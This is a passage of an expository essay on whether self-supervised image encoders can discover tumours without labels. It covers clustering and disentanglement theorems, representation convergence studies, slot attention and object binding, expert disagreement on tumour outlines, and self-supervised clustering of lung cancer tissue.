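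Consistency is the easiest of the three to doubt. Suppose that twenty tumour patches form one group, and that we shrink the distances within each half of the group to a hundredth while leaving the halves as far apart as before. The patches now form two tight clumps, perhaps two subtypes of the tumour, but consistency requires the rule to keep them in one group. Later work has modified the axioms so that single linkage satisfies them, and so does k-means if the data divide clearly enough into clusters. Kleinberg's theorem shows that no rule can have all three original properties for all possible data, but a particular collection of images may still have one clearly best grouping. The theorem also takes the distances as given, whereas an encoder's distances result from training.

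### Hidden factors that images cannot reveal

Some researchers have tried to recover the separate causes behind an image instead of sorting images into groups. For a tissue patch, these might be the type of tissue and the strength of the stain. They call a representation disentangled if changing one cause changes only one number in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

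Their theorem assumes two or more hidden factors, *z*₁ to *z*_d, that vary continuously and independently of one another. Under these conditions there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that every new factor depends on all the old ones, while the new factors together have exactly the same distribution as the old. The proof constructs them:

*f*(*u*) = *g*⁻¹(*h*⁻¹(*A* *h*(*g*(*u*))))

- *g* converts each factor to a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.
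- *h* converts each of those numbers to one with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).
- *A* mixes the results by a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries.
- *h*⁻¹ and *g*⁻¹ undo the two conversions.

The construction works because rotating independent standard normal variables gives independent standard normal variables again. Suppose tissue *t* and stain *s* are two such variables, and define *a* = (*t* + *s*)/√2 and *b* = (*t* − *s*)/√2. Both *a* and *b* have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent. Any process that produces images from *t* and *s* can be rewritten to produce them from *a* and *b*, since *t* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *s* = (*a* − *b*)/√2. Both accounts predict the same images with the same frequencies. We therefore can't tell from the images alone that *t* is a real property of the tissue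 and *a* is a mixture of tissue and dye, however many slides we collect.

This result concerns the axes of a representation and has little bearing on groups. When the factors are normally distributed, *f* is a rotation or reflection, which leaves every distance between patches unchanged, so k-means would find the same clusters with or without it. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover a factor with only two values, such as whether a patch contains a tumour. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. The bias then has to suit both the network and the data.

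They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of simple images, such as shapes, toys and cars, whose factors they knew. They used six methods, with six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

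Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as the error in reconstructing the images, were poor predictors of which networks were good. When they chose a setting by its score on one collection of images and applied it to another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen network in 59.3% of trials. The networks were much smaller than current encoders, and the images were far simpler than those of tissue. Still, the experiment shows that a network may separate tissue from stain by luck without its developers being able to tell.

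### Natural kinds

These theorems allow for every mathematically possible grouping or mixture, but some may fit the world better than others. Philosophers call a group a "natural kind" if its members are alike because of how the world is, not just because we classify them together. In Richard Boyd's influential account, the members of many kinds share a cluster of properties because an underlying mechanism keeps those properties together. Willard Van Orman Quine used natural kinds to answer Goodman. He argued that evolution has shaped our sense of similarity, because creatures that generalised badly tended to die before reproducing.

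If a mechanism makes many properties occur together, images of its products should cluster in one region of the embedding space, with few images between that region and the next. A learner could then find the kinds by looking for dense regions. We can prove that this works in some cases, such as when the images in each group follow a normal distribution. Enough unlabelled data will then determine the number of groups and the centre, shape and size of each. But the proof depends on that assumption, and a learner that relied on it would split a curved or lopsided group of tumours into several normal groups.

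Uncontrolled cell division changes the nuclei and the glands together, so a patch of obvious bowel cancer differs from healthy bowel in many related ways, which should leave a gap between the two. Borderline cases may be harder to separate, because an adenoma can turn into cancer gradually and patches from intermediate stages may fill the gap. A single patch also may not show the invasion or spread that makes a tumour malignant.

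Even where the data have gaps, they may not separate tumours as a whole from other tissue. Bowel cancer and brain cancer could each form a separate group. A dense group is evidence that something in the world produced it, but the cause need not be disease. Slides from one laboratory can also form a group, because they share dyes, procedures and a scanner. The laboratory is a real mechanism that keeps these properties together, so "slides from this hospital" fits much of Boyd's description of a natural kind.

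### What extra information can settle

A model is identifiable if the observed data determine its hidden factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order or units. The model Locatello and colleagues studied is not identifiable, but additional information can make such models identifiable without category labels.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka showed in 2016 that a network can recover independent hidden sources from a recording if the statistics of those sources change over time. They divided the recording into segments and trained the network to tell which segment each moment came from. Under their assumptions, one more linear step turns the network's features into a separate output for each source, which is a function of that source alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues later extended the approach to use other recorded variables in place of time, provided that the sources are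 independent once the variable is known and that their distributions change enough with it.

Altered views of one image can also help. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that self-supervised learning can separate "content", which the views share, from "style", which the alterations change. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each image determines its hidden factors and that the alterations sometimes change every part of the style. Under these assumptions, a network that matches the views while spreading out its embeddings recovers all of the content and none of the style. In the staining example, randomly changing the colour makes the stain part of the style.

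A single slide has no time dimension, but repeated scans of one patient do, and a growing tumour is one of the things that would change between them. The result on altered views applies more directly to pathology encoders. As long as the alterations leave the signs of a tumour intact, those signs belong to the content. However, the theorem guarantees only that the content can be recovered as a whole. Cell shape, tissue type and any trace of the scanner that survives the alterations can still be mixed together, as *t* and *s* were. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the embeddings retain information about tumours, but it does not guarantee that tumour patches lie close together, or even that a linear probe could separate them.

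### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) lists the hypothesis's three proposed causes: networks that learn more varied tasks need to capture more of what underlies the data, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks in general favour simple solutions.

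If networks with different designs and training data settle on much the same arrangement, the freedom that the theorems allow matters less in practice. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the networks converge to. Networks could also converge because their designers gave them similar biases, so convergence alone does not show that they have found divisions that exist in the world.

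Much of the evidence comes from a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each image, the researcher finds the *k* nearest neighbours in each of two networks and calculates the share that appears in both sets. Two unrelated networks would share *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of images. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarities between all pairs of images.

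Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on such measures by chance. Wide networks have more numbers in each embedding, which raises CKA even for unrelated networks. Deep networks have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers has more chances to find a high one. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images of one network many times, recalculated the score each time, and took a high value from the results as a threshold τ. The corrected score is

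*s*_cal = max( (*s* − τ)/(*s*_max − τ), 0 )

where *s* is the original score and *s*_max the highest possible one. With a score of 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, the corrected score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of one vision network and one language network, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language network's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

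Others have since disputed how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items by the shortest possible set of links. Better networks agreed more on these links too, which the paper interpreted as global convergence. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links shared by the pairs of networks it studied joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local result. It also showed that the correction can itself remove a trend in CKA when researchers pick the best match over all layers, and it treats global convergence as an open question.

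According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap collapses on larger collections unless *k* grows in proportion, and concludes that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test. In a larger collection, an image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the same *k* tests agreement on finer differences. These differences matter for tumours because two networks could both separate glands from fat but disagree on which glands are cancerous.

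### Convergence on medical images

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly on medical images in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026). They compared 18 public encoders and trained 101 more networks under controlled conditions. They set *k* at 0.4% of the number of images.

| Comparison | Images | Share of neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
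| Two random sets of neighbours | Any | 0.004 |
| A public encoder and an untrained network | Chest X-rays | 0.036 |
| Two public encoders, on average | Chest X-rays | 0.091 |
| Two public encoders, on average | Tissue patches | 0.300 |
| UNI and Phikon-v2 | Tissue patches | 0.603 |
| Two networks trained with labels, differing only in random seed | Chest X-rays | 0.062 to 0.100 |
| Two networks trained by self-distillation, masked reconstruction or contrastive learning, differing only in random seed | Chest X-rays | 0.411 to 0.802 |

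On chest X-rays, two public encoders share fewer than one in ten neighbours. Their limited agreement depends more on the source of the X-ray and the angle of view than on the medical findings. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also asked two radiologists which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. None of the encoders matched the radiologists' choices significantly more often than chance.

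The agreement on tissue patches is much better, at three neighbours in ten. Some of it may come from shared training methods, since UNI and Phikon-v2, for example, both use the DINOv2 recipe. But that can't be the whole explanation. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) correlated six encoders' distances between patches and found that Virchow2 resembled UNI2 less than any of the other encoders, although both used DINOv2. Each encoder's average correlation with the other five was between 0.419 and 0.523.

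Agreement between pathology encoders also tends to weaken at higher magnification. In *MOSAIC*, Chanda and Madiraju (2026) measured linear CKA between encoders on two collections of cancer slides. Between 5× and 20× magnification, the average fell from 0.555 to 0.498 on one collection and from 0.517 to 0.459 on the other. Network width could inflate all of these scores, but it is the same at each magnification, so it probably does not explain the fall. Chanda and Madiraju suggest that the encoders diverge as fine detail becomes more important. Pathologists rely on such detail to recognise many cancers.

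The networks trained with labels converged least, which is surprising if labels fix the categories. A likely reason is that a label only specifies which side of a boundary an image belongs on. The images on each side can be arranged in many ways, and different random seeds lead to different arrangements. Self-supervised training compares or rebuilds individual images, so it constrains the arrangement more tightly, although not necessarily to match medical categories.

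Two networks can give the same image different nearest neighbours and still contain much the same information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 4,096 unlabelled chest X-rays to fit a linear mapping from one encoder's embeddings to another's. Classifiers trained on one encoder to detect 14 chest findings then kept 98.7% of their original score for ranking positive cases above negative ones when applied to the other. If the same holds for tumours, separately trained encoders would contain the same information that a classifier trained on labels needs to find them, but clustering their embeddings without labels could still produce different groups for each encoder.

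## Marking off one thing from its surroundings

A nearest-neighbour test treats each image as a single item, so two tissue patches can match without anything settling where in either patch the tumour lies. Settling that takes individuation, which has three parts:

- Boundary: some points belong to the thing and others do not.
- Unity: everything inside the boundary belongs to one thing, and not to two things that touch.
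- Persistence: it remains the same thing over time, even if it moves or grows.

A system can mark off a thing from its surroundings without knowing what kind of thing it is. It can also classify an image without marking off anything in it. Suppose a system computes an embedding for each small square of a tissue patch separately, averages the embeddings and classifies the average. Shuffling the squares would not change the average, so the system would give the same answer for a solid nest of tumour cells filling a third of the patch as for the same squares scattered all over it. It could classify every patch correctly without finding the nest's boundary, treating the nest as one thing or being able to follow it from one image to the next.

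### Slot attention

Some networks have a component built to divide an image into things. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the best-known one. It has a small number of slots, each a list of numbers that should come to describe one object. The slots start at random and then compete for the parts of the image over several rounds. *MetaSlot* (2025) sets out the steps of each round:

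1. The network computes a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ for each location *i* in the image, and a query *q*ⱼ for each slot *j*. The product *k*ᵢ·*q*ⱼ is large when the location matches the slot.
2. It divides each location among the slots: *A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*k*ᵢ·*q*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₗ exp(*k*ᵢ·*q*ₗ/√*d*), where *d* is the length of a key and the sum runs over all slots.
3. It computes a weighted average for each slot: *u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ / Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ.
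4. A small network combines *u*ⱼ with the old slot to give the new one, and the next round begins.

Each location's shares add up to 1 in step 2, so the slots compete: one can gain a larger share only if the others lose some. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the procedure to a soft version of k-means, with the slots as cluster centres.

Suppose an image has two bright locations, both described by (2, 0), and two dark ones, both (0, 2). Two slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If we leave out the learned transformations and the division by √*d*, the first slot's share of each bright location is 60% in the first round. The weighted average then moves that slot towards the bright locations, and its share rises to 69%, 82% and 93% in the next three rounds. A slight difference between the slots has grown until each one covers mostly one kind of location. The slots are given random starting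 values because identical slots would stay identical.

The training signal usually comes from rebuilding the image. *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (2024) describes a version in which a decoder turns each slot into a coloured picture and a mask that determines where the picture shows. Training reduces the squared difference between the combined pictures and the original, so nobody has to supply outlines of the objects. The network probably divides the image into objects because a slot can hold only so much, and one coherent thing is easier to describe than halves of two different things.

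That reasoning works best for simple scenes of evenly coloured objects. According to *FORLA* (2025), recent systems for harder images rebuild a foundation model's embeddings instead of the pixels, so they depend on whatever grouping those embeddings already contain. The usual design also fixes the number of slots in advance, much as k-means fixes the number of clusters.

### Object binding in vision transformers

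DINO, DINOv3 and UNI are vision transformers without slots. They cut an image into squares and repeatedly update each square's embedding with information from the others, using attention weights to set how much each square contributes. Caron and colleagues found that DINO's attention picked out the main object in a photograph fairly well, but this doesn't show that the network represents two adjacent objects separately.

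Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this directly. Object binding is the grouping of an object's parts and features into one whole. They trained a probe to take the embeddings *x* and *y* of two squares and estimate the probability that both belong to the same object:

*P*(same object) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

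Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe learns the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constant *b*. On photographs of everyday scenes, always answering "different" would be correct 72.6% of the time. The probe was correct 90.2% of the time with DINOv2, 84.2% with a network trained on category labels and only 76.3% with a masked autoencoder. Binding therefore depends on the training task and doesn't come automatically with the transformer design. However, the probe learned from objects that people had outlined.

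Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe separated the individual cars in the middle layers of DINOv2, but in the later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. This is only one image, but it suggests that a network can lose information about which object is which as it gets better at representing their categories.

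The network also seems to use the binding signal. When Li and colleagues shuffled that part of the embeddings among the squares of each image, the overlap between predicted and true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINO's training loss rose. Shuffling may have damaged other information too, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that binding causes better performance.

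A high average can hide a good deal. Two squares from the same object are usually close together, so a probe could do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of linking two squares of one object changes with the distance *d* between them, and fitted the curve

*P*(same | *d*) = *a e*^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

For DINOv3 on the COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 squares apart. The range λ was about 5.5 squares and the floor *c* was about 0.43. On another collection, the probe linked 97.5% of pairs within the smallest objects and 61.6% of pairs within the largest.

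Singal accepts that some decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring squares often look alike. The floor is more informative, and it seems to depend on category. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap produced by plain similarity between embeddings. So far, the evidence for binding in these networks shows local coherence and a weaker grouping by kind. This falls short of individuation, which would treat the far ends of a long object as parts of one thing and two similar neighbours as separate things.

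### Common motion

Parts that move together usually belong to the same object. In 1983 the psychologists Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether four-month-old infants use this cue. They showed each infant a rod moving back and forth behind a box that hid its middle, until the infant lost interest. They then removed the box and alternately showed a complete rod and two short rods with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, and these infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had perceived a single rod behind the box. Infants showed no such preference after a display in which nothing moved, even though the visible ends were aligned and looked the same. They also seemed to perceive two visible parts as one object when the parts moved together but differed in shape and colour.

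Kellman and Spelke suggested that humans may be born with a notion of things that hold together and move as units. Later experiments made this less certain. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had perceived only the two visible pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that two-month-olds could perceive one rod if the box hid less of it. Johnson and colleagues later found that three-month-olds who looked more at the moving parts were more likely to perceive a whole, which suggests that infants learn by gathering the right information.

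But newborns might fail because they see motion poorly. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues reported in 2006 that newborns perceived the rod as whole when it jumped between positions instead of gliding. Newly hatched chicks that had imprinted on a partly hidden object also preferred the complete one, despite having very little experience to learn from. The evidence fits an inherited tendency to see partly hidden objects as whole, which needs adequate vision and improves with experience, though looking times can be interpreted in other ways.

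Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, turned the cue into a training method. They cite the 1983 experiment as showing that infants learn to perceive unity, a stronger claim than Kellman and Spelke made. Their system starts with 7,163 hours of video, about two-thirds of it filmed from vehicles. An existing program estimates the optical flow, which is the direction and distance each pixel moves between frames. The system then joins neighbouring pixels whose flow differs by no more than a set amount, drops regions of fewer than 100 pixels and treats the largest region as background. This yielded 195 million frames with approximate object masks.

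This also works for objects that are not moving. When the camera moves sideways past a parked car, the car shifts further across the image than the building behind it, so the flow changes abruptly at the car's edge.

The masks then train a second network that receives only still images. For two pixels with embeddings *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, the loss is

- ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² if both lie in the same foreground region
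- max(1 − ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖, 0)² if they lie in different regions.

Two pixels on different cars add 0.36 to the loss if their embeddings are 0.4 apart, and nothing if they are at least 1 apart. The loss therefore pushes apart the embeddings of two objects of the same kind, which the DINO models tend to be weak at separating. In a second stage, the trained network proposed more masks, and the system kept those whose edges matched jumps in the flow closely enough. That raised the total to 421 million frames.

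The masks remain sparse, covering 16.6% of the foreground that the segmentation program SAM 2 found in a sample of frames. About half the frames had at least one matching object, and where objects matched, the overlap was about 82% of their combined area. In tests on driving scenes, the network estimated distances slightly better than DINOv3, with an average relative error of 4.2% against 4.4%. It detected objects in three dimensions better than DINOv3 when both networks were small (a combined score of 50.8 against 47.2) but worse when both were large (52.9 against 56.4). These tests measure usefulness for driving, where the training videos gave the system an advantage. The evidence that it separates individual objects is mainly example images, in which similarity to a chosen point stays within one object.

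The result doesn't settle the dispute about infants. The network learned to group pixels in still images, but Li, Wang and colleagues built in the rule that things that move together belong together. An infant might inherit that rule and learn the rest in a similar way.

### The same cues on tumours

Most tumours don't move independently of the tissue around them. A tumour in the liver rises and falls with the liver as the patient breathes, so grouping by motion would tend to mark off the organ rather than the tumour. A doctor who presses on a benign breast lump can often slide it under the skin, whereas a cancer may be fixed to the tissue it has invaded. Motion therefore distinguishes some harmless lumps better than dangerous ones. In video from inside the bowel, a polyp that sticks out would shift against the wall behind it as the camera moves, but a flat growth would not. Grouping by motion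 can't be used on a slice of stained tissue, because nothing in it moves.

Grouping by appearance can fail because parts of the same tumour can look different. A glioblastoma, the most common malignant tumour that starts in the adult brain, often has a dark centre of dead tissue, a rim that brightens with contrast agent and a zone of swelling around it. Slots that compete on similarity could easily take one part each. A transformer's embeddings might link neighbouring parts of the tumour. But if Singal's results carry over to scans, the embeddings would bind the far sides of a large tumour weakly and might merge two nearby metastases, the growths that form when a cancer spreads.

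Some tumours also have no edge to find. In a diffuse glioma, cancer cells spread between healthy brain cells and along nerve fibres, and biopsies can find them in tissue that looks normal on MRI. Carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells that have not yet broken through the layer on which they grow. It often forms no lump, and in the breast it largely takes the shape of the milk ducts it fills. Leukaemia, a cancer of blood-forming cells, spreads through the bone marrow and blood, so it does not count as a tumour if a tumour is defined as a mass.

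### How far experts agree on the edge

If a tumour has a clear boundary, trained people should draw it in about the same place. De Sutter, Dirks and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver ground-truth variability limits performance of automated glioblastoma segmentation on [18F]FET PET*, had two of four experts outline each of 125 glioblastomas. The scans show where a radioactive amino acid collects, as it does in tumour cells. The median overlap between the two outlines (Dice score) was 0.787, and the median pair agreed along the whole surface only with a tolerance of 17 millimetres. The average tumour volume was 31.6 millilitres, equal to a sphere about 39 millimetres across. The 17-millimetre gap may partly reflect regions that one expert included and the other left out.

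The experts all set the threshold for tumour at 1.6 times the average signal in a region of healthy brain they marked on the opposite side. An earlier biopsy study had found that this factor best separated tumour from healthy tissue. But marking a slightly different healthy region changes the threshold, and so the tumour's outline. When De Sutter and colleagues gave a network the thresholded image of the expert whose outline it had to match, its median Dice score was 0.901, compared with 0.768 when they gave it the other expert's. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from where the threshold falls, and less from which lump the experts meant to outline.

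Radiologists agree better when tumours are clearer. In *Measurement variability of radiologists when measuring brain tumors* (2025), sixteen radiologists measured twelve nearly spherical brain tumours. The combined error within and between radiologists was 6.8% to 7.2% when they measured diameters and 13.6% to 22.2% when they judged size by eye. Repeat estimates by eye of the same tumour wrongly implied growth of 20% or more in 25.5% of cases, compared with 1.1% for measured diameters. The paper describes its figures as a minimum because round tumours are easy to measure. The study tested size, not outlines.

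Agreement can be low because a thing is small, even if its edge is clear. If two observers outline a spherical tumour and one draws the radius a millimetre larger, the Dice score is 0.93 for a tumour 40 millimetres across but only 0.73 for one of 10 millimetres. *Defining tumor growth in vestibular schwannomas* found more disagreement about smaller tumours in a study of benign tumours of the nerve for hearing and balance. Across five observers and 100 patients, the limits of disagreement about volume were 26.8% for the smallest quarter of tumours and 4.8% for the largest.

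High agreement can also mislead, because experts may share a rule for drawing an outline where the tumour has no edge. In *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*, experts from twelve centres reached a median Dice score of 0.92 against a consensus outline in two patients with gliomas of a kind that typically infiltrates the brain. They were marking the volume to irradiate, which normally includes a margin around the visible tumour to cover unseen tumour cells. The same experts scored only 0.47 and 0.64 on the optic chiasm, a small normal structure where the optic nerves cross.

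Tumours can also be easy to outline in some images and difficult in others. In *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting intraoperative ultrasonography during brain tumour surgery* (2025), Jamjoom, Sluijters and colleagues asked 18 neurosurgeons to outline tumours on nine ultrasound images. The average Dice score was 0.87 on images taken before removal began and 0.32 on images taken near its end, when little tumour remained and surgery had disturbed the tissue. For neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, *Automated segmentation of pediatric neuroblastoma on multi-modal MRI* (2025) reports an average of 0.81 between observers, whereas an earlier study of such tumours found 0.97.

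Experts who disagree about a thing's edge often agree about its middle. *Turning Noise into Signal* (2025) maps how many of eight raters included each point of a brain metastasis. In its example, agreement is high inside the tumour and low at the boundary. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends and the valley begins, but climbers agree on which mountain they are standing on. A thing with a vague boundary can still be marked off from its surroundings, as long as most points are clearly inside or outside it.

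### Which tumours are objects

| Growth | Boundary | Unity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestibular schwannoma | Usually clear | One mass | Repeated scans can follow its size |
| Brain metastases | Clear centre, less certain edge | Each is one mass, though the disease is the same | Scans can follow each one |
| Diffuse glioma | Gradual, with cells beyond what is visible | One region, or several joined by unseen cells | Scans follow only the visible part |
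| Carcinoma in situ of the breast | Largely that of the ducts | May extend through branching ducts | Difficult to follow without samples |
| Leukaemia | None | Descent from a common cell | Blood and marrow tests follow it |

A compact tumour is a distinct object, so a system that is good at separating objects from their surroundings could in principle find it without having the category "tumour". A diffuse glioma, like a mountain, has no sharp edge, so any exact outline of it includes a decision about where to stop. Carcinoma in situ takes most of its shape from normal anatomy, so a system could trace a duct perfectly without detecting the abnormal cells inside.

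Leukaemia doesn't occupy a single region of the body that a system could outline. Its cells belong together because they descend from one altered cell, and an image of the blood doesn't show descent. Each cell has a fairly clear edge under the microscope, so a system could mark off each one, but it would still have to sort the cells by kind to find the leukaemia.

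## Tumour as a group: what unlabelled medical images yield

Leukaemia has no edge to trace, but its cells differ in kind from healthy ones, as do the cells of many tumours with vague boundaries. A system that groups tissue by appearance might therefore group tumours together even where it could not outline them. Claudio Quiros, Coudray and colleagues (2024) tested how well such grouping works in lung cancer in *Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning*. Their method, Histomorphological Phenotype Learning (HPL), sorts tissue into clusters without labels, and pathologists then work out what each cluster contains.

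### From slides to clusters

The researchers used 541 slides from 452 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-forming cells. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour samples. The researchers cut each slide into square tiles about 0.45 millimetres wide, dropped tiles with less than 60% tissue, and adjusted the colours to make slides from different laboratories look more alike. This left 432,231 tiles.

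An encoder turned each tile into 128 numbers. It had learned from 250,000 lung cancer tiles by Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that compares two altered views of each tile. The loss is

*L* = Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ², where the second sum leaves out *j* = *i*

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a batch of tiles, between number *i* in the embeddings of the first views and number *j* in the embeddings of the second. The first term falls as each number agrees more closely between the two views. The second, weighted by λ, falls as different numbers become uncorrelated, so that each adds information the others lack. Collapse would keep the loss high, because a number that is the same for every tile can't correlate with anything. The views differed in colour and slightly in zoom, so the encoder could lower the loss by ignoring both.

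HPL then links each tile to its 250 nearest neighbours and applies the Leiden algorithm, which looks for clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside. The algorithm tries to maximise

*H* = (1/2*m*) Σ_c (*e*_c − γ *K*_c²/2*m*)

- *m* is the total number of links.
- *e*_c is the number of links inside cluster *c*, counted from both ends.
- *K*_c is the number of link ends that belong to tiles in *c*, so *K*_c²/2*m* is the value of *e*_c to expect if the links were random.
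- γ, the resolution, sets how strictly a cluster has to beat that expectation.

Suppose six tiles form two triangles joined by one link. If γ is 1, *H* is 0.36 when each triangle is a cluster and 0 when all six tiles are in one cluster. If γ is 0.2, *H* is 0.76 for two clusters and 0.80 for one. The same links can therefore give two groups or one, depending on the researcher's choice of γ.

Claudio Quiros and colleagues chose γ with a score that rewards compact clusters and clusters with tiles from many hospitals, which gave 46 clusters. The score doesn't use diagnoses, but it discourages grouping by hospital. The number of neighbours also affects the clusters. The researchers built the links from a sample of 200,000 tiles. If a rare kind of tumour supplied only 50 of them, at least 201 of the 250 neighbours of each would show something else. Such a tumour would probably end up in a cluster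 with other tissue.

### What the lung clusters contained

The 46 clusters come from a second run of the algorithm. After the first run, the researchers looked through the clusters and removed 22,658 tiles they judged to be artefacts. *Self-supervised artificial intelligence predicts recurrence, metastasis and disease specific death*, which applied HPL to a skin cancer, included the same step and ended with 26 clusters. Someone who knows what tissue should look like therefore influences the clusters before anyone names them. The cleaning was incomplete, since one of the final lung clusters consists of folded tissue and another of tiles at the edge of a sample.

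Most of the other clusters correspond to something a pathologist would recognise. Some contain normal lung, cartilage, blood vessels, bleeding, dead tissue or dense inflammation. Lung adenocarcinoma grows in six classical patterns, such as "lepidic", in which the cells line the existing air spaces, and "solid", in which they form sheets without glands. Each of the six is the main pattern in at least one cluster. At least seven clusters are mostly solid tumour, and they differ in features such as how many immune cells they contain, how well the tumour cells hold together, and whether bands of supporting tissue (stroma) run through them.

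No cluster came from a single patient or hospital. Every cluster except the smallest contained tiles from at least 78 of the 452 patients and 8 of the 33 institutions, so the clusters reflect more than the quirks of individual cases.

Some clusters mixed tumour with other tissue. The pathologists titled one "inflamed compact stroma, sparse tumor", and another contained both low-grade cancer and non-malignant cells that had changed type. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, tiles with cancer cells lay mostly in the left half and normal lung in the lower right, with stroma containing varying amounts of tumour in between.

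### How pathologists named the clusters

Three pathologists, all co-authors on the study, each examined 100 random tiles from every cluster. They first recorded whether the cluster consisted mainly of tiles containing tumour. If so, they chose the two most common growth patterns from a list, and otherwise they chose from a list of other tissues. They also rated inflammation and dead tissue, and could add comments. The researchers combined the pathologists' answers into a short title for each cluster.

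So the division into tumour and non-tumour came from people, who were asked about it in the first question on the form. The algorithm had produced 46 numbered clusters of tiles, with nothing to show which clusters belonged together. Tumour versus non-tumour is one of about 35 trillion ways to merge 46 clusters into two groups.

But the tiles were already grouped when the pathologists named the clusters, so their 46 answers in effect sorted about 410,000 tiles, or nearly 9,000 per answer. This would have been impossible if each cluster had held a random mixture. The drawback is that every tile gets its cluster's title. When Claudio Quiros and colleagues compared the titles with areas that pathologists had outlined on other slides, a cluster titled "fibrillar stroma" was unusually common in areas marked as acinar tumour, a gland-forming pattern. They attribute this to stroma that the pathologists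 had included in their outlines. Both descriptions can be right, because a pathologist who marks a region as tumour doesn't usually exclude the tissue between the glands.

### Tumour type and survival

HPL describes a slide by the share of its tissue in each cluster, for example 30% in one and 12% in another. To test whether these shares reflect the type of cancer, the researchers trained a logistic regression to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, another common lung cancer. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it scores a random slide of one type higher than a random slide of the other. The AUC was 0.930 on slides from TCGA hospitals that supplied no training slides for the regression and 0.990 on 138 slides from New York University. Because the regression was trained on the diagnoses, its AUC measures separability, as the result of any labelled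 probe does.

Using more clusters made little difference, but using far fewer lowered the AUC. The researchers attribute the drop to clusters merging patterns that distinguish the two cancers. A coarser grouping does not necessarily make the larger medical categories clearer.

The survival tests used the same shares to predict which patients would die sooner. The usual measure is the concordance index, the probability that in a pair of patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. Guessing gives 0.5. HPL scored 0.60 on TCGA patients and 0.65 on patients from New York. In cross-validation among the New York patients, it scored 0.74 for recurrence. On 256 slides with a pathologist's grade, the clusters scored 0.72 and the grade 0.64, though the confidence intervals overlap (0.67 to 0.77 and 0.58 to 0.71).

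All of these patients had tumours, so the predictions depended on differences among tumours and the tissue around them. Solid tumour with few immune cells raised the predicted risk of recurrence, and inflamed tissue with low-grade growth lowered it. The regression would work equally well if nobody had named the clusters, although it requires data on when patients relapsed or died.

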